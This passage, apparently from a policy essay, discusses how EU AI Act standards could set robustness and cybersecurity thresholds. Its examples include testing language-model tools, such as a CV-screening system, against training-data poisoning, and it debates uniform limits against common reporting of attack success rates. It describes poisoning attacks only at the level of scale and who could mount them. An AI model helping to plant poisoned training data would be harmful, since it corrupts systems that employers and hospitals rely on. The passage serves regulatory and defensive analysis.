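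The list leaves the provider to choose the indicators for judging its cybersecurity and the thresholds that count as appropriate, and to explain those choices. A provider could answer that it tested 50 poisoned CVs and accepted a 10% success rate, and an inspector couldn't determine from the list whether that was good enough. The question is still worth asking, because a provider that has to write down a threshold and defend it can't rely on the word "appropriate" alone.

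The recruitment tool that Punzi and colleagues examine uses another company's language model without training it further, so the tool's provider has no training process to test with a poisoned copy. The Act entitles the provider to fairly general documentation about the model, while the detailed account of how the developer trained it goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. A contract might give the provider more, but otherwise only the developer could carry out the 250-document test, and the provider would still be responsible for the result.

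### One number or many

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a robustness standard has to depend on context. A provider should first ask "robustness of what", meaning which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and then "robustness to what", meaning which disturbances the system has to withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter that protects children from harmful videos should almost never let one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. For a shoplifting detector, false alarms might be acceptable if they mean it misses fewer thefts.

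They compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One, on kidney cancer, tested six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. The other, on tuberculosis, trained a network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both used the same general type of network for similar work, but a doctor would have learned little from either test about the other system's main risk.

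Their paper is about disturbed inputs, but its argument also applies to poisoned training data. For a hospital that fine-tunes on 5,000 of its own records, 250 poisoned records would be 5% of the data and would probably mean that an insider had helped. For a developer that collects 260 million web pages, a spammer could produce 250 poisoned pages in a few days. A rule that set the same number for both would require the hospital to prepare for an unlikely attack and the developer to prepare for a modest one.

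Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would define terms and principles, and sector standards would list likely disturbances and suitable tests. A public repository would collect current methods and benchmarks, and providers could add their own experience to it. The tests could then change faster than a formal standard can, which is especially important when attackers adapt.

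The obvious objection is that providers will choose attacks they can beat. Tamponi and colleagues also worry about arbitrary choices, but argue that the sector standards would narrow the options. That could work for medical imaging, where many organisations face similar risks and can share the cost of writing a standard. It is less convincing for a new use with three providers and no independent experts. Somebody also has to decide what goes into the repository, and the companies with the most experience to share are those the standard is supposed to constrain.

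Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, wants a small number of general requirements, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. It also wants the requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide the choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. The Commission is more flexible in its formal request for standards, where it asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can match to a system's purpose.

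There is still a respectable case for uniform numbers. If one provider reports a 2% attack success rate against 50 poisoned CVs and a competitor reports 10% against 500, an employer can't tell which tool is safer. A common test would make the two comparable, give small companies a clear target, and spare inspectors from arguing about every provider's assumptions. A limit that proved too lenient would still exclude the worst products, and regulators could tighten it.

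The cylinder for testing toys works for these reasons, but attackers adapt to a standard and children's throats don't. If a standard published a limit of 250 documents, attackers would know to plant 500, and providers would have little reason to prepare for more than 250. Regular revision helps only if it keeps pace with attackers, and prEN 18282 reached its public enquiry more than eight months late.

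A common way of reporting provides much of the benefit of uniformity without requiring a common pass mark. Every provider that fine-tunes a model could report the attack success rate for 10, 100 and 1,000 poisoned examples, on a single try and over 32 tries. It could also report the number of training runs and the result for an unpoisoned copy. An employer could then compare the two recruitment tools, and a standard for hospitals could set a stricter limit than one for recruiters.
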